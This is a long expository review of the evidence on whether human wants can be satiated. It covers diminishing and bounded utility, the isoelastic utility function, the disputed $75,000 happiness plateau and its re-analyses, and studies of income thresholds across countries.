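# Are Human Wants Satiable? The Empirical Evidence

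## What it would mean for a want to be satiable

A person is satiated with something when more of it would bring them no further gain. Most people reach that point with water after a few glasses. Economists have long asked whether people can also reach it with money, or with goods and services taken together, and psychologists have more recently used surveys to study the question. The answer matters for judging how much people who are already rich gain from further economic growth, and how much more good a dollar does in a poor household than in a wealthy one.

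Introductory economics courses teach two ideas about wants that seem to conflict. OpenStax's *What Is Economics, and Why Is It Important?* says that human wants "seem to be virtually infinite", and that scarcity arises because limited resources cannot meet them all. OpenStax's *Key Terms* gives the law of diminishing marginal utility. Utility is the satisfaction or value a person gets from what they consume, and marginal utility is the gain from one more unit of money or goods. Under the law, each further unit tends to add less utility than the one before. If that holds for money too, one might expect wants to run out eventually.

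Marshall (1890), in *Principles of Economics*, argued that wants are endless in variety but that each separate want has a limit. A person might pay ten shillings for a single pound of tea a year rather than go without, buy ten pounds at two shillings each, and have no use for more than about thirty even if it were free. Money is different, because someone who has enough tea can spend it on something else. Marshall did think that money loses value to people as they grow richer, but it can do so without becoming worthless. In his example, a clerk on £100 a year walks to work in heavier rain than a clerk on £300, because the fare means more to him.

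Modern theory still holds that people can have enough of one good but not of everything. Pettini (2014), in *Beyond Non-Satiation*, describes how the first idea follows from diminishing marginal utility and the second from a separate assumption, the axiom of non-satiation. Under the axiom, a person is always better off with more goods or more money. Economists have technical reasons to assume this, because several standard results about markets and rational choice depend on it. It is less clear how many believe it describes people. The social psychologist Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, collects textbook passages that present unlimited wants as fact, but also quotes a journal editor and economics professor who put the number of economists seriously believing in literal non-satiation at "very, very small".

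### Falling, bounded, or zero

Marginal utility can fall forever without reaching zero. Total utility may then grow without limit, or it may approach a finite ceiling that it never reaches. In the second case utility is bounded, even though more is always better. Satiation is a stronger condition than either diminishing marginal utility or bounded utility. It requires marginal utility to reach zero at some finite amount, called the satiation point, beyond which having more is no better.

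Ramsey drew these distinctions in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) while working out how much a nation should save. As a community accumulates capital, its enjoyment might stop rising, approach a finite limit, or rise to infinity. He dismissed the last possibility, asserting without data that economic causes alone could never give more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment. He called the highest obtainable rate "Bliss", whether a community could reach it or only approach it.

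Wants can also change over time. Marshall limited his law to a person whose character and tastes stay the same. He noted that hearing more good music may strengthen someone's taste for it, and he thought avarice and ambition were often insatiable. Ramsey likewise allowed that inventions might raise the level of bliss by giving people new needs. So a person could have enough of everything now on sale and still want more in ten years. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, use "insatiable" to mean that unfulfilled wants persist at higher incomes because new wants always replace satisfied ones. Comparing rich and poor people in a single year cannot settle whether wants are insatiable in this sense.

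### The isoelastic function

Most attempts to put numbers on all this use one formula, the isoelastic utility function:

u(c) = c^(1−ε) / (1−ε), with u(c) = ln c when ε = 1.

Here c is consumption (or income) and ε is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. Marginal utility is c^(−ε). With ε = 0 every dollar is worth the same, and the higher ε is, the faster extra dollars lose value.

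Whether utility is bounded above depends on the exponent, 1−ε. If ε is below 1, the exponent is positive and c^(1−ε) grows without limit as c grows. If ε is exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which also grows without limit, though slowly. If ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so c^(1−ε) shrinks towards zero as c grows. The formula divides this by a negative number, so utility rises towards a ceiling of zero without reaching it. The negative values have no meaning of their own, because adding a constant moves the whole curve up without changing its shape.

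Two cases show how different the curves are, with present consumption set to 1.

| Consumption | Utility if ε = 1 | Utility if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 2.08 | −0.125 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | −0.001 |
| rising for ever | no limit | approaches 0 |

With ε = 1, each doubling adds 0.69, so the thousandth adds as much as the first. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this curve in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that some critics find it very inaccurate because it makes the step from $2 to $4 worth exactly as much as the step from $512 to $1,024. With ε = 2, each doubling halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. The first doubling brings half of all the gain that any amount of wealth could bring. Ten doublings, from 1 to 1,024, bring 99.9 percent of it, but the person would still prefer 1,025 to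 1,024.

A bound can also be so remote that it hardly matters. Consumption has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/(ε−1)) to close half the gap to the ceiling. It has to double when ε = 2, quadruple when ε = 1.5, and rise a thousandfold when ε = 1.1. Published estimates of ε mostly lie somewhat above 1, where small differences in ε change this factor the most.

The formula has two limitations. Its marginal utility is positive at every level of consumption, so fitting it to data rules out a satiation point in advance. It also holds ε constant at all those levels, although any data cover only a limited range of incomes. A made-up table in Ramsey's paper shows the danger. In it, a family's utility is 5 at £500 a year, 6 at £1,000, 7 at £2,000 and 8 at £5,000, where he placed bliss. An economist who saw only the families between £500 and £2,000 would find that utility rises by one unit each time income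 doubles, fit a logarithm, and conclude that utility has no limit.

### What could reveal a bound

Choices between more and less money cannot reveal the shape of the curve. People with ε = 0, ε = 1 and ε = 2 all take the larger amount every time. Their choices rank all amounts identically, and any curve that keeps this ranking fits the choices equally well, whether or not it has a ceiling. To find the shape, a researcher has to learn how much better one amount is than another, which requires a second measure.

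Gambles supply one. Suppose a person faces an even chance that their consumption will either halve for good or multiply by some factor. With ε = 1, the person accepts if the factor is more than 2, since halving consumption lowers utility by as much as doubling raises it. With ε = 2, halving takes utility from −1 to −2, a loss of 1. Utility can never reach its ceiling of 0, so any gain is smaller than 1 and the person refuses however large the prize. More generally, if utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize can make up for any finite loss of utility at any odds. If utility has an upper limit, there are odds at which no prize is large enough to make up for the loss.

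The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that utility must have a limit. Bernoulli had wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every flip. The average payout is infinite, but if utility is logarithmic, the game is worth only a modest sum. HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* gives Menger's reply that if the prizes grow fast enough for their utility to double with each flip, the expected utility is infinite again. Only a limit on utility keeps it finite in every such game. But the argument is about which preferences lead to sensible choices, and nobody could ever pay out the prizes, so it doesn't settle what real people's utility is like.

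Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a gamble with higher stakes. He supposes, for illustration, that artificial intelligence raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of ending human life. If ε = 1, the best policy is to run the technology for 40 years, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If ε = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. People with either value of ε want more consumption, but those with the higher value would risk less to get it.

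The trade between money and years of life, on which Jones relies, is itself a way to measure utility. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) treats lifetime utility as the number of years lived multiplied by the utility of each year, with death set at zero. The level of utility matters here, not just marginal utility as in most of economics, because a person who buys an extra year gets all the utility in it. Jones estimates that people in the United States value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so a year is worth about six years' consumption. On that scale, utility today is 6. If ε = 2, the ceiling is 7, and infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only a sixth. The two values of ε also give different predictions. A person who consumed twice as much would value a year of life at 13 times their own consumption if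 ε = 2, but at only 6.7 times if ε = 1.

Hall and Jones think this helps explain why health care grew from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In their view, a third car adds little, but another year of life does not lose its value in the same way. The usual rival explanation is the arrival of expensive new treatments. They answer that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists. Even if they are right, the trend does not show that utility is bounded, because by their own account logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, would also raise the health share.

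A researcher can also ask people how well their lives are going, say from 0 to 10, and compare the answers at different incomes. This is the most direct method, but it needs an assumption about the scale, usually that a step from 5 to 6 represents the same gain as a step from 8 to 9. The scale also limits answers to 10, whether or not well-being itself has a limit.

### Needs that depend on other people

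So far a person's utility has depended only on what that person has. Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, thought this was true of only some needs. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above other people. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs within about a century, and forecast a fifteen-hour working week.

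Keynes meant something weaker than satiation when he wrote about satisfying needs. In his sense, absolute needs are satisfied once people prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic purposes. People can reach that point while more goods would still benefit them, as long as an hour with friends would benefit them more. Pettini reports that most of the economists who later revisited the essay thought Keynes was wrong about the future, and that they generally didn't distinguish needs from desires. Without that distinction his prediction makes little sense, because an endless supply of desires leaves the economic problem unsolved by definition.

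If everyone's income doubles, nobody moves up in rank, so people can put any amount of resources into seeking rank without the population as a whole becoming more satisfied. Economists call goods positional when their value to the owner depends on how they compare with what others have. When richer people in a country report better lives than poorer people, the gap may come from what money buys or from being ahead of others, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two. Keynes also had to assume no important increase in population, because total wants can keep growing with the number of people even if each person's wants are limited.

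### Reported well-being, stated wants and behaviour

Marshall remarked in a footnote that a complete study of wants would need separate accounts of people's desires and the satisfactions they get, which might differ considerably. Some desires are impulsive, especially those that come from emulating others. Some come from habit, and many rest on expectations that are never met. He believed that nobody could measure desires or satisfactions directly, so economists used what people do as a measure of both.

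Researchers have since tried all three routes. Reported well-being includes experienced well-being, which is how people feel from moment to moment or day to day, and life satisfaction, which is how they rate their life as a whole. Stated wants are what people say they would like to have. For example, in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their absolutely ideal life. Behaviour covers how long people work, what they buy as they grow richer, and which risks they will take or pay to avoid.

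Of the three senses of satiation, the point at which having more no longer benefits a person is closest to what well-being surveys try to measure. What people say they want and what they keep pursuing can mislead in either direction. A person may name a modest ideal sum because they have never pictured what a larger one could do, or may keep chasing pay rises out of habit long after the money has stopped affecting how they feel.

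## The $75,000 plateau and its re-analysis

The best-known claim that money has a satiation point comes from a survey of Americans. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and Deaton reported that people's day-to-day feelings improve with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then stop improving. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in different data. He and Kahneman then reanalyzed his data and published a joint explanation of the conflicting results in 2023, but other researchers dispute parts of it.

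### The Gallup survey

In 2008 and 2009 the polling company Gallup telephoned about 1,000 US residents a day. The psychologist Kahneman and the economist Deaton analysed more than 450,000 of the responses. To measure life satisfaction, interviewers asked people to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. To measure experienced well-being, they asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt various emotions "during a lot of the day yesterday". Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers on happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into a score for positive feelings. They averaged worry and sadness into a second score, which they called blue affect, and looked at stress separately.

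Kahneman and Deaton plotted all of these measures against the logarithm of income, so that equal distances along the axis stood for equal percentage differences. If every doubling of income brings the same gain, the curve seems to level off when plotted against dollars, whereas a real plateau is flat on either kind of axis. They thought this apparent levelling had misled earlier researchers into seeing a plateau in life satisfaction across countries.

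The evidence for a plateau came from the three highest income groups. The ladder score rose by 0.23 from the $60,000 to $90,000 group to the $90,000 to $120,000 group, and by another 0.23 in the group above $120,000. At the first step, positive feelings also rose by 0.8 percentage points and blue affect fell by 1.3, but neither changed by a statistically significant amount at the second. Stress did not change significantly at either step. Kahneman and Deaton reasoned that if the top two groups felt the same, the satiation point must fall somewhere in the $60,000 to $90,000 group. $75,000 is just the midpoint of that group. About a third of American households had higher incomes.

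The case for a plateau was stronger for blue affect (sadness and worry) than for positive feelings. Within the published margins of error, positive feelings could have risen by as much as 0.7 points between the top two income groups, almost as much as between the third- and second-highest groups. Blue affect could have fallen by at most about 0.3 points.

Kahneman and Deaton suggested that above $75,000, more money may no longer help people do what matters most to their feelings, such as spending time with people they like and avoiding pain and disease. They also suggested that high incomes may bring drawbacks that cancel out the benefits. Lack of money seemed to make other troubles worse. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, 38 percent of those with a headache reported sadness and worry, compared with 19 percent of those without one. Among people with less than $1,000 a month, the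 figures were 70 and 38 percent.

### Reports in real time

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, asked 33,391 employed American adults how they felt in the moment, rather than asking them to remember the previous day. Their phones prompted them at random times, typically three times a day for several weeks, to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". This method, called experience sampling, produced 1,725,994 reports. Killingsworth averaged each person's reports and compared the averages with household income.

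Killingsworth found a linear-log pattern, in which the same percentage rise in income goes with the same rise in experienced well-being. Households on $20,000 and $60,000 differed in well-being by as much as households on $60,000 and $180,000. To test for a plateau, he fitted separate lines to incomes up to $80,000 and above it. The slopes were nearly identical, at 0.109 and 0.110 standard deviations of well-being for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income. (A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.) Life satisfaction also rose steadily with income and was more closely related to it, with a correlation of 0.17 compared with 0.09 for experienced well-being.

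Killingsworth also asked, less often, about twelve specific feelings. Below $80,000, higher income was associated mainly with lower levels of negative feelings, while above $80,000 it was associated more with higher levels of positive ones such as confidence, interest and pride. He thought poorer people might have many sources of suffering that money can remove, and that fewer of these remain as income rises.

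Killingsworth suspected that the yes/no questions had created the plateau. Someone who enjoyed yesterday answers yes whether the day was pleasant or the best of the year. Even in the lowest income group of the Gallup survey, more than 70 percent of answers about positive feelings were already at the maximum, as were well over 80 percent in the upper groups. If richer people felt better still, their answers could hardly reflect it. On his own scale, only 5.5 percent of responses were at the maximum.

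Killingsworth's sample had its own weaknesses. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and only 36 percent were men. He replied that their incomes closely matched the census, and that their life satisfaction rose with income in the same way as in representative surveys. This makes it less likely that the way participants were recruited produced the pattern, but the evidence is indirect because nobody had collected real-time reports from a representative sample. His sample also included few very rich people. About 91 percent of participants had household incomes below $200,000, and only 1.2 percent had more than $500,000. He counted everyone in that top group as having $625,000.

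### The joint re-analysis

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together in an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three accepted that average happiness, their term for experienced well-being, kept rising with income, but they also thought the Gallup plateau was too robust to dismiss. They hypothesized that both patterns were real, but that the plateau applied only to an unhappy minority.

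"Income and Emotional Well-being: A Conflict Resolved" (2023) argues that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness rather than happiness. At high incomes, the average score was 89 percent of the maximum for positive feelings and 81 percent for the absence of worry and sadness. The paper compares the questions to a dementia test that most elderly people pass easily, which shows how severe a patient's dementia is but cannot rank healthy people by intelligence.

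A plateau in yes/no answers therefore shows what happens to only one part of the population. Suppose people answer yes whenever their day was better than some fixed level, and 15 percent answer no at every income above $90,000. Then the 15th percentile of happiness, the point below which the unhappiest 15 percent fall, is at that level for each of those incomes and has stopped rising. The answers would be the same whether or not people above the 15th percentile were getting happier as income rose.

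Killingsworth and colleagues looked for this in the phone data using quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates how average happiness changes with income, while quantile regression can do the same for the 15th percentile, the median or any other point in the happiness ranking. They split the data at $100,000 and fitted a line on each side, because the Gallup income group that contained the plateau ended at $90,000, or about $97,000 after inflation. Here are their slopes for the less happy part of the distribution, in points on a 100-point scale for each one-unit rise in log income.

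| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile, happiness was about 2.6 points higher at $100,000 than at $25,000, but only about 0.5 points higher at $400,000 than at $100,000. From the 25th percentile upwards, happiness clearly kept rising with income above $100,000. The position of the break fits the Gallup survey well, since between 11 and 19 percent of well-off people in that survey gave the unhappy answer. Killingsworth and colleagues suggested that the troubles that remain at high incomes may be ones money cannot relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

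"Flat" here means that the upper slope did not differ significantly from zero. The margin of error around 0.34 extends to about 1.0, more than half the slope below $100,000. So even if their model is right, unhappy people above $100,000 might still gain from more money, only more slowly, which would be diminishing marginal utility rather than satiation.

"Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved" reports that among the happiest people, at the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster with log income above $100,000 than below it (P = 0.023). This counts against the idea that the phone scale also had too little room at the top, which should have flattened the line. But the result was not predicted and came from one of five slope comparisons. A common correction for five tests would require a P-value below 0.01, which the flattening at the 15th percentile meets (P = 0.0002) and this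 result does not.

Killingsworth found that, on average, a given percentage increase in income went with the same rise in happiness at high incomes as at low ones. He noted that each extra dollar therefore matters less the more a person earns. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, argue that marginal utility is no lower at high incomes than at low ones, and that this weakens the case for giving extra weight to poor people's gains in cost-benefit analysis. The data don't support their claim about marginal utility, because for a dollar to bring as much happiness at $200,000 as at $50,000, the same percentage increase would have to bring four times as much happiness at the higher income.

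### The size of the effect

Income accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in happiness between people (a correlation of 0.09). Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale in households earning $250,000 than in those earning $15,000, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. If happiness follows a bell curve at each income, a random person from the richer group would report being happier than a random person from the poorer group about 59 times in 100.

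Killingsworth and colleagues also cited Gallup survey data showing that a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on feelings as a weekend or being a caregiver, and less than a third of the effect of a headache. In the summer of 2026 the writer Cassie Pritchard used these comparisons to argue that income matters too little to build a political programme on. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Re re re Pritchard on liberal happiness* that, because a rich person is rich every day, the right comparison is with a headache that never goes away rather than one that spoils a single day.

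Alexander is right that duration matters, and an effect can be important to the people who experience it even if the correlation is low. But he overstates the comparison with caregivers by describing them as looking after a disabled relative full time. Kahneman and Deaton counted anyone who currently helped care for an elderly or disabled relative or friend. The headache comparison is also rough, since people who had a headache yesterday may be unhappier for other reasons too.

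Happiness rises slowly with income along the linear-log pattern. Going from $15,000 to $250,000 multiplies income by almost 17 and adds five points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, gaining 20 points would take four such increases, which would multiply income by about 77,000 in all. A household that started on $250,000 would need some $19 billion a year.

This is not a reliable forecast, because the data end far below such incomes. The scale also stops at 100, so the pattern has to break down somewhere. As with Ramsey's invented family, a logarithm that fits the middle of the range may fail beyond it. These data also cannot establish whether happiness has an upper limit. If the true curve had an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.1, it would have a ceiling, but the gain from doubling income would be only about a tenth smaller at $150,000 than at $50,000, which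 is too small a difference to detect reliably in a sample of this size. The phone reports are still evidence against a satiation point at $75,000 for most people.

### The disputed threshold

Killingsworth and colleagues assumed that any break would come at $100,000 instead of estimating its position from the phone data. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) objected to this and to their fitting a separate line on each side, which meant the two lines did not have to meet. At the 15th percentile they do not meet, and happiness jumps upwards at exactly $100,000. The 2023 paper does not mention this jump, and the account of miseries that money cannot relieve would not explain it.

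In another re-analysis of the published data, Arslan required the lines to meet at $100,000 and found no significant change in slope at any of the percentiles in question. He also fitted flexible curves that could bend anywhere, and checked whether the bends were real by testing how well each model predicted observations left out of the fitting. The curves did slightly better than straight lines at the lower percentiles, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. Any flattening in the curves occurred only above $200,000, where there are few observations. The plateau among unhappy people, the joint paper's main new finding, therefore depends heavily on the choice of model.

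Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reached a different result by estimating the threshold from the data. He kept two straight lines, tried different places for the break, and chose the one that left the smallest squared errors. The best position was between $175,000 and $250,000. Above it, happiness was flat both on average and at all five percentiles that Killingsworth and colleagues had examined, including the happiest. On this analysis, everyone has a satiation point, but at more than twice the income in the original claim.

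There are several reasons to be cautious about that plateau. Just over 9 percent of the sample, about 3,000 people, had incomes in the brackets above Bennedsen's threshold. The data assign each of them one of three values ($250,000, $400,000 or $625,000), so the flat line is fitted to only three distinct incomes. His procedure also picks a best break even when the true relationship is a straight line, and it doesn't require the lines on either side of the break to meet. Arslan's test is a better check of whether any bend improves the fit, and it found no clear improvement at the percentiles he examined. Bennedsen calls for more research before anyone draws definite conclusions.

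Kahneman died in March 2024, before Arslan's letter appeared in print, and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. However, Killingsworth published a study of millionaires in 2024, which is relevant to incomes where the phone data are sparse. For now, the phone data show average happiness rising steadily with income up to about $200,000, but they are too sparse to establish what happens above that.

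### Differences between people and the effect of money

All of these analyses compare different people at different incomes. Kahneman and Deaton warned that their data did not imply that people would be indifferent to a raise from $100,000 to $150,000. The raise might well please them until they got used to it. Richer people may also be happier for reasons other than their money, in which case making others as rich would not make them as happy. Cheerfulness may help people earn more, and good health may raise both income and mood.

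Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, pointed out that the joint re-analysis did not adjust for any such factors. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers had written that they were "simply describing cross-sectional associations". But they opened by asking whether larger incomes make people happier, and later wrote that the suffering of the unhappy group diminishes as income rises. Rohrer and Wenz thought a disclaimer could not prevent readers from taking this as a causal claim. In 2021 Killingsworth had adjusted for age, gender, marriage and education, though not for health or temperament, and most of the link between income and happiness remained.

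Rohrer and Wenz also object that the 15th percentile is a rank that different people hold at different incomes. This is a problem even if income does affect happiness. Suppose that every unhappy person who becomes richer feels better, but that some highly paid jobs make previously contented people miserable. The newly miserable would take the lowest ranks, and happiness at the 15th percentile might not rise. There would appear to be a plateau among the unhappy, although money had helped everyone who was unhappy to begin with. Ruling this out requires assuming that people keep roughly the same rank as their incomes change. Rohrer and Wenz find that implausible, because money can solve some people's problems much better than others'.

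Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work* describes a later study by Killingsworth, in which he found from more than 1.8 million reports that happiness rose steadily with income outside working hours but not during them. Most people were less happy at work the more they earned. High earners in the 2021 data were also more likely to say they had too little time. If demanding jobs make people less happy, comparing high and low earners could understate the effect of money alone.

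The surveys recorded household income before tax, but Arslan noted that people may benefit only from what they can spend. Because tax rates rise with income, a household that goes from $100,000 to $200,000 before tax usually has less than twice as much to spend. Some flattening at high incomes could therefore appear even if each doubling of spending money brought the same gain in happiness. Differences in household size, debt and the cost of living also make incomes harder to compare.

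The reasons for the link are also hard to establish from such data. In Killingsworth's sample, the sense of being in control of one's life accounted statistically for 74 percent of the association between income and experienced well-being, and trouble paying bills accounted for 38 percent. (The two overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100.) Money may give people more control, which makes them happier, but happy people may also feel more in control, whatever they earn. Happiness rose with income over four times as steeply among people who said money was important to them as among those who said it was not. Perhaps money does more for people who care about it, or perhaps people who earned more and felt no better decided that it was unimportant. Researchers can separate these possibilities better when people receive money by chance, as with lottery prizes and randomised cash grants.

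## The search for an income threshold across countries

Before the American dispute over $75,000, several economists had proposed satiation points for whole countries, at much lower incomes. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) collected these claims, most of which put the threshold between $8,000 and $25,000 a year per person. The British economist Richard Layard, for example, wrote in 2003 that happiness appeared to be independent of income in countries above $15,000 per person. Nobody had formally tested these claims. Many came from glancing at graphs that showed income in dollars, a format that Kahneman and Deaton thought had misled researchers.

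### Fixed cut-offs

Stevenson and Wolfers tested a strong claim, that well-being is unrelated to income above the threshold, and a weaker one, that the relationship is less steep above it than below. They plotted well-being against the logarithm of income, fitted two straight lines that met at the threshold, and compared the slopes. They used the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in most countries to place their lives on the 0-to-10 ladder. Across 155 countries, the average score rose by 0.67 standard deviations for each one-unit rise in log income per head above $15,000, and by 0.25 below it. The relationship was steeper among rich countries, contrary to both claims, and it stayed steeper when they moved the threshold to $8,000 or $25,000.

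They then compared people within 98 countries, using a household income of $15,000 as the cut-off. The slope was steeper above it in 61 countries and shallower in 37. Other cut-offs, including one that separated the richest quarter of each country from the rest, gave no better support for a threshold.

These results are strong evidence against the thresholds economists had proposed, but much weaker evidence against higher ones. A line fitted to everyone above $15,000 mostly reflects people not far above that level, so a flat stretch among the richest 1 percent would hardly change its slope. Stevenson and Wolfers's graphs for the 25 most populous countries leave out the richest tenth of each population. They also used an American poll with an unusually high top bracket, for household incomes above $500,000, but only eight people were in it, all of them "very happy".

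Income brackets can also distort the slope. Suppose people in an open-ended top bracket average $300,000, but a researcher records them all at $500,000. On a logarithmic axis, this more than doubles their distance from people earning $200,000, so the same gain in well-being produces a slope less than half as steep. Recording their incomes too low would make the slope too steep, which would hide a real flattening.

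### A flexible curve for 164 countries

*Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb, Tay and colleagues, 2018) estimated the threshold from the data instead of choosing it in advance. It used World Poll interviews with 1.7 million people in 164 countries and fitted splines, which are curves made of smoothly joined pieces that can rise steeply at some incomes and flatten at others. Worldwide, life satisfaction stopped rising with income at $95,000 and positive feelings at $60,000, while negative feelings stopped falling at $75,000.

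Jebb and colleagues adjusted for household size by dividing each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it, because the same income goes further in a smaller household. The $95,000 threshold therefore applies to a person living alone, and a family of four would need $190,000 to reach it. Without an adjustment like this, large families with a high total income but little per person would be grouped with people who are much better off, which could artificially flatten the curve.

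The main weakness is that few people had incomes above the threshold. Of the 1.2 million people in the life-satisfaction analysis, 12,800, or about 1 percent, had incomes above $95,000. The result therefore depends on how freely the curve can bend, which is set by its number of knots. Jebb and colleagues usually started with six knots, looked at the plot, and removed some if the curve seemed to be following noise. For negative feelings in Western Europe, the threshold was $95,000 with six knots and $50,000 with four.

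Above the global threshold, life satisfaction averaged 7.40, slightly below the curve's value of 7.58 at the threshold. In Medical Xpress' *Money only buys happiness* (2018), Jebb suggested that people at this level compare themselves with others, and that the highest incomes may have drawbacks. Ray, in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, lists heavier workloads, more responsibility and greater demands on people's time as drawbacks.

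Mistakes in the income data could also produce a dip of this size. The average score in the whole sample was about 5.5. If 9 percent of the people recorded above $95,000 were average respondents whose incomes had been entered too high, they would lower the group's score by about 0.2 points. Only about one such error per thousand people interviewed would be enough. Jebb and colleagues checked the poll's incomes against official statistics in the United States, Australia and Hong Kong, and found no sign that the poll had too many high incomes, but errors this rare would hardly show in such a comparison. The researchers also found the same $95,000 threshold when they used only people who had given an exact income, so the threshold does not come from the incomes Gallup filled in for people who gave none.

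In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) analysed the same poll and found that a logarithmic curve fits the poorer three-quarters of the world's people well. Most people in the richest quarter are more satisfied than the curve predicts. This may be because richer respondents tend to live in countries with other advantages, which Jebb and colleagues adjusted for but this simple curve does not.

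The thresholds for feelings are based on more data. In North America, 21 percent of the sample had incomes above the $65,000 threshold for positive feelings. But these scores come from yes-or-no questions like those behind the American plateau, and the average score at the threshold was already 88 percent of the maximum. Killingsworth's objection that such questions leave too little room for scores to rise therefore applies here too.

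### Five national surveys

The French statistics office, INSEE, published the most detailed case for an income threshold in life satisfaction. Germain (2024), in *Bien-être ressenti et revenu*, used large household surveys from five countries to estimate the threshold and the slope between income and life satisfaction on either side of it. He put the threshold at about €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany, €45,000 in the United Kingdom, €60,000 in Australia and €80,000 in the United States. He calls satiation full if the slope above the threshold is zero or close to it, and partial if it is merely much lower than the slope below. He finds only partial satiation in Australia and the United States.

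Germain also adjusts incomes for household size, so a French couple would need about €45,000 between them to reach the threshold. Incomes are after tax, except in the American survey. The French figures come from tax and social security records, which are more reliable for high earners than what people tell an interviewer.

The thresholds depend on how he treated the ratings. His preferred model only separates people who rate their lives above the average from everyone else. This requires less of the data, but the model cannot detect a move from 8 to 9. When he used the full ratings, he needed two changes in slope to describe three of the countries. The table converts those slopes into the gain associated with a doubling of income, in points on a 0-to-10 scale.

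| Country | Income at each bend | Gain below the first bend | Gain between bends | Gain above the last bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €28,500 | 0.83 | – | 0.14 |
| United Kingdom | €44,800 | 0.21 | – | 0.00 |
| Germany | €13,800 and €44,200 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Australia | €15,200 and €28,000 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| United States | €24,400 and €77,400 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Only the British line becomes flat. In France, income above the threshold would have to rise twelvefold to add half a point. Germain reasonably describes this as almost no effect, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a slope of zero. The American slope at the top is the same as the French one. In Australia, the line levels off early and then rises again, with no bend near €60,000. Germain found that richer Australians were more satisfied with their health and jobs but less satisfied with their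 free time, and thinks these differences largely offset each other.

The French and German surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so Germain could also test whether a person's satisfaction changes when their income does. In France, the link was about a quarter as strong above the threshold as below it, and in Germany about a third as strong. Differences in temperament between richer and poorer people therefore don't fully explain the flattening.

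Even if the flattening is real, there may be no threshold. On a smooth curve with an elasticity of marginal utility (ε) of 2, doubling an income of €40,000 adds half as much utility as doubling an income of €20,000. Fitting two straight lines to such a curve will still produce a bend. Germain acknowledges that a sharp break is not self-evident, and he also fitted a smooth curve of this kind, the isoelastic function. His estimates of ε were about 2.0 for France, 1.8 for Germany, 1.6 for the United Kingdom and the United States, and 0.6 for Australia. When ε is above 1, utility has an upper bound but keeps rising towards it, so the data for four of the five countries can also be read as showing that nobody is ever satiated.

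This also helps explain why Germain disagrees with Stevenson and Wolfers about countries such as France. He had about 150,000 French observations with incomes from official records. The World Poll interviews roughly a thousand people per country in a typical year and uses the incomes they report. A gradual decline in the slope is easy to miss in a sample of that size.

### Higher thresholds in richer countries

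If people became satiated once they could afford a fixed set of goods, the threshold should be about the same everywhere after adjusting for prices. Germain's thresholds differ by a factor of almost three. Part of the gap arises because he converted currencies at market exchange rates, which ignore differences in the cost of living, and because the American incomes are before tax. He also pooled 26 European countries and found a bend at €28,000, which he took as a sign that absolute income matters more than relative income. But this result can't show that the countries share a threshold, because he assumed they did when he fitted the model.

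Jebb and colleagues found thresholds for life satisfaction ranging from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand, and concluded that satiation occurs at higher incomes in wealthier regions. One exception was the Middle East and North Africa, where the threshold was higher than in North America although the median income was only about a third as large.

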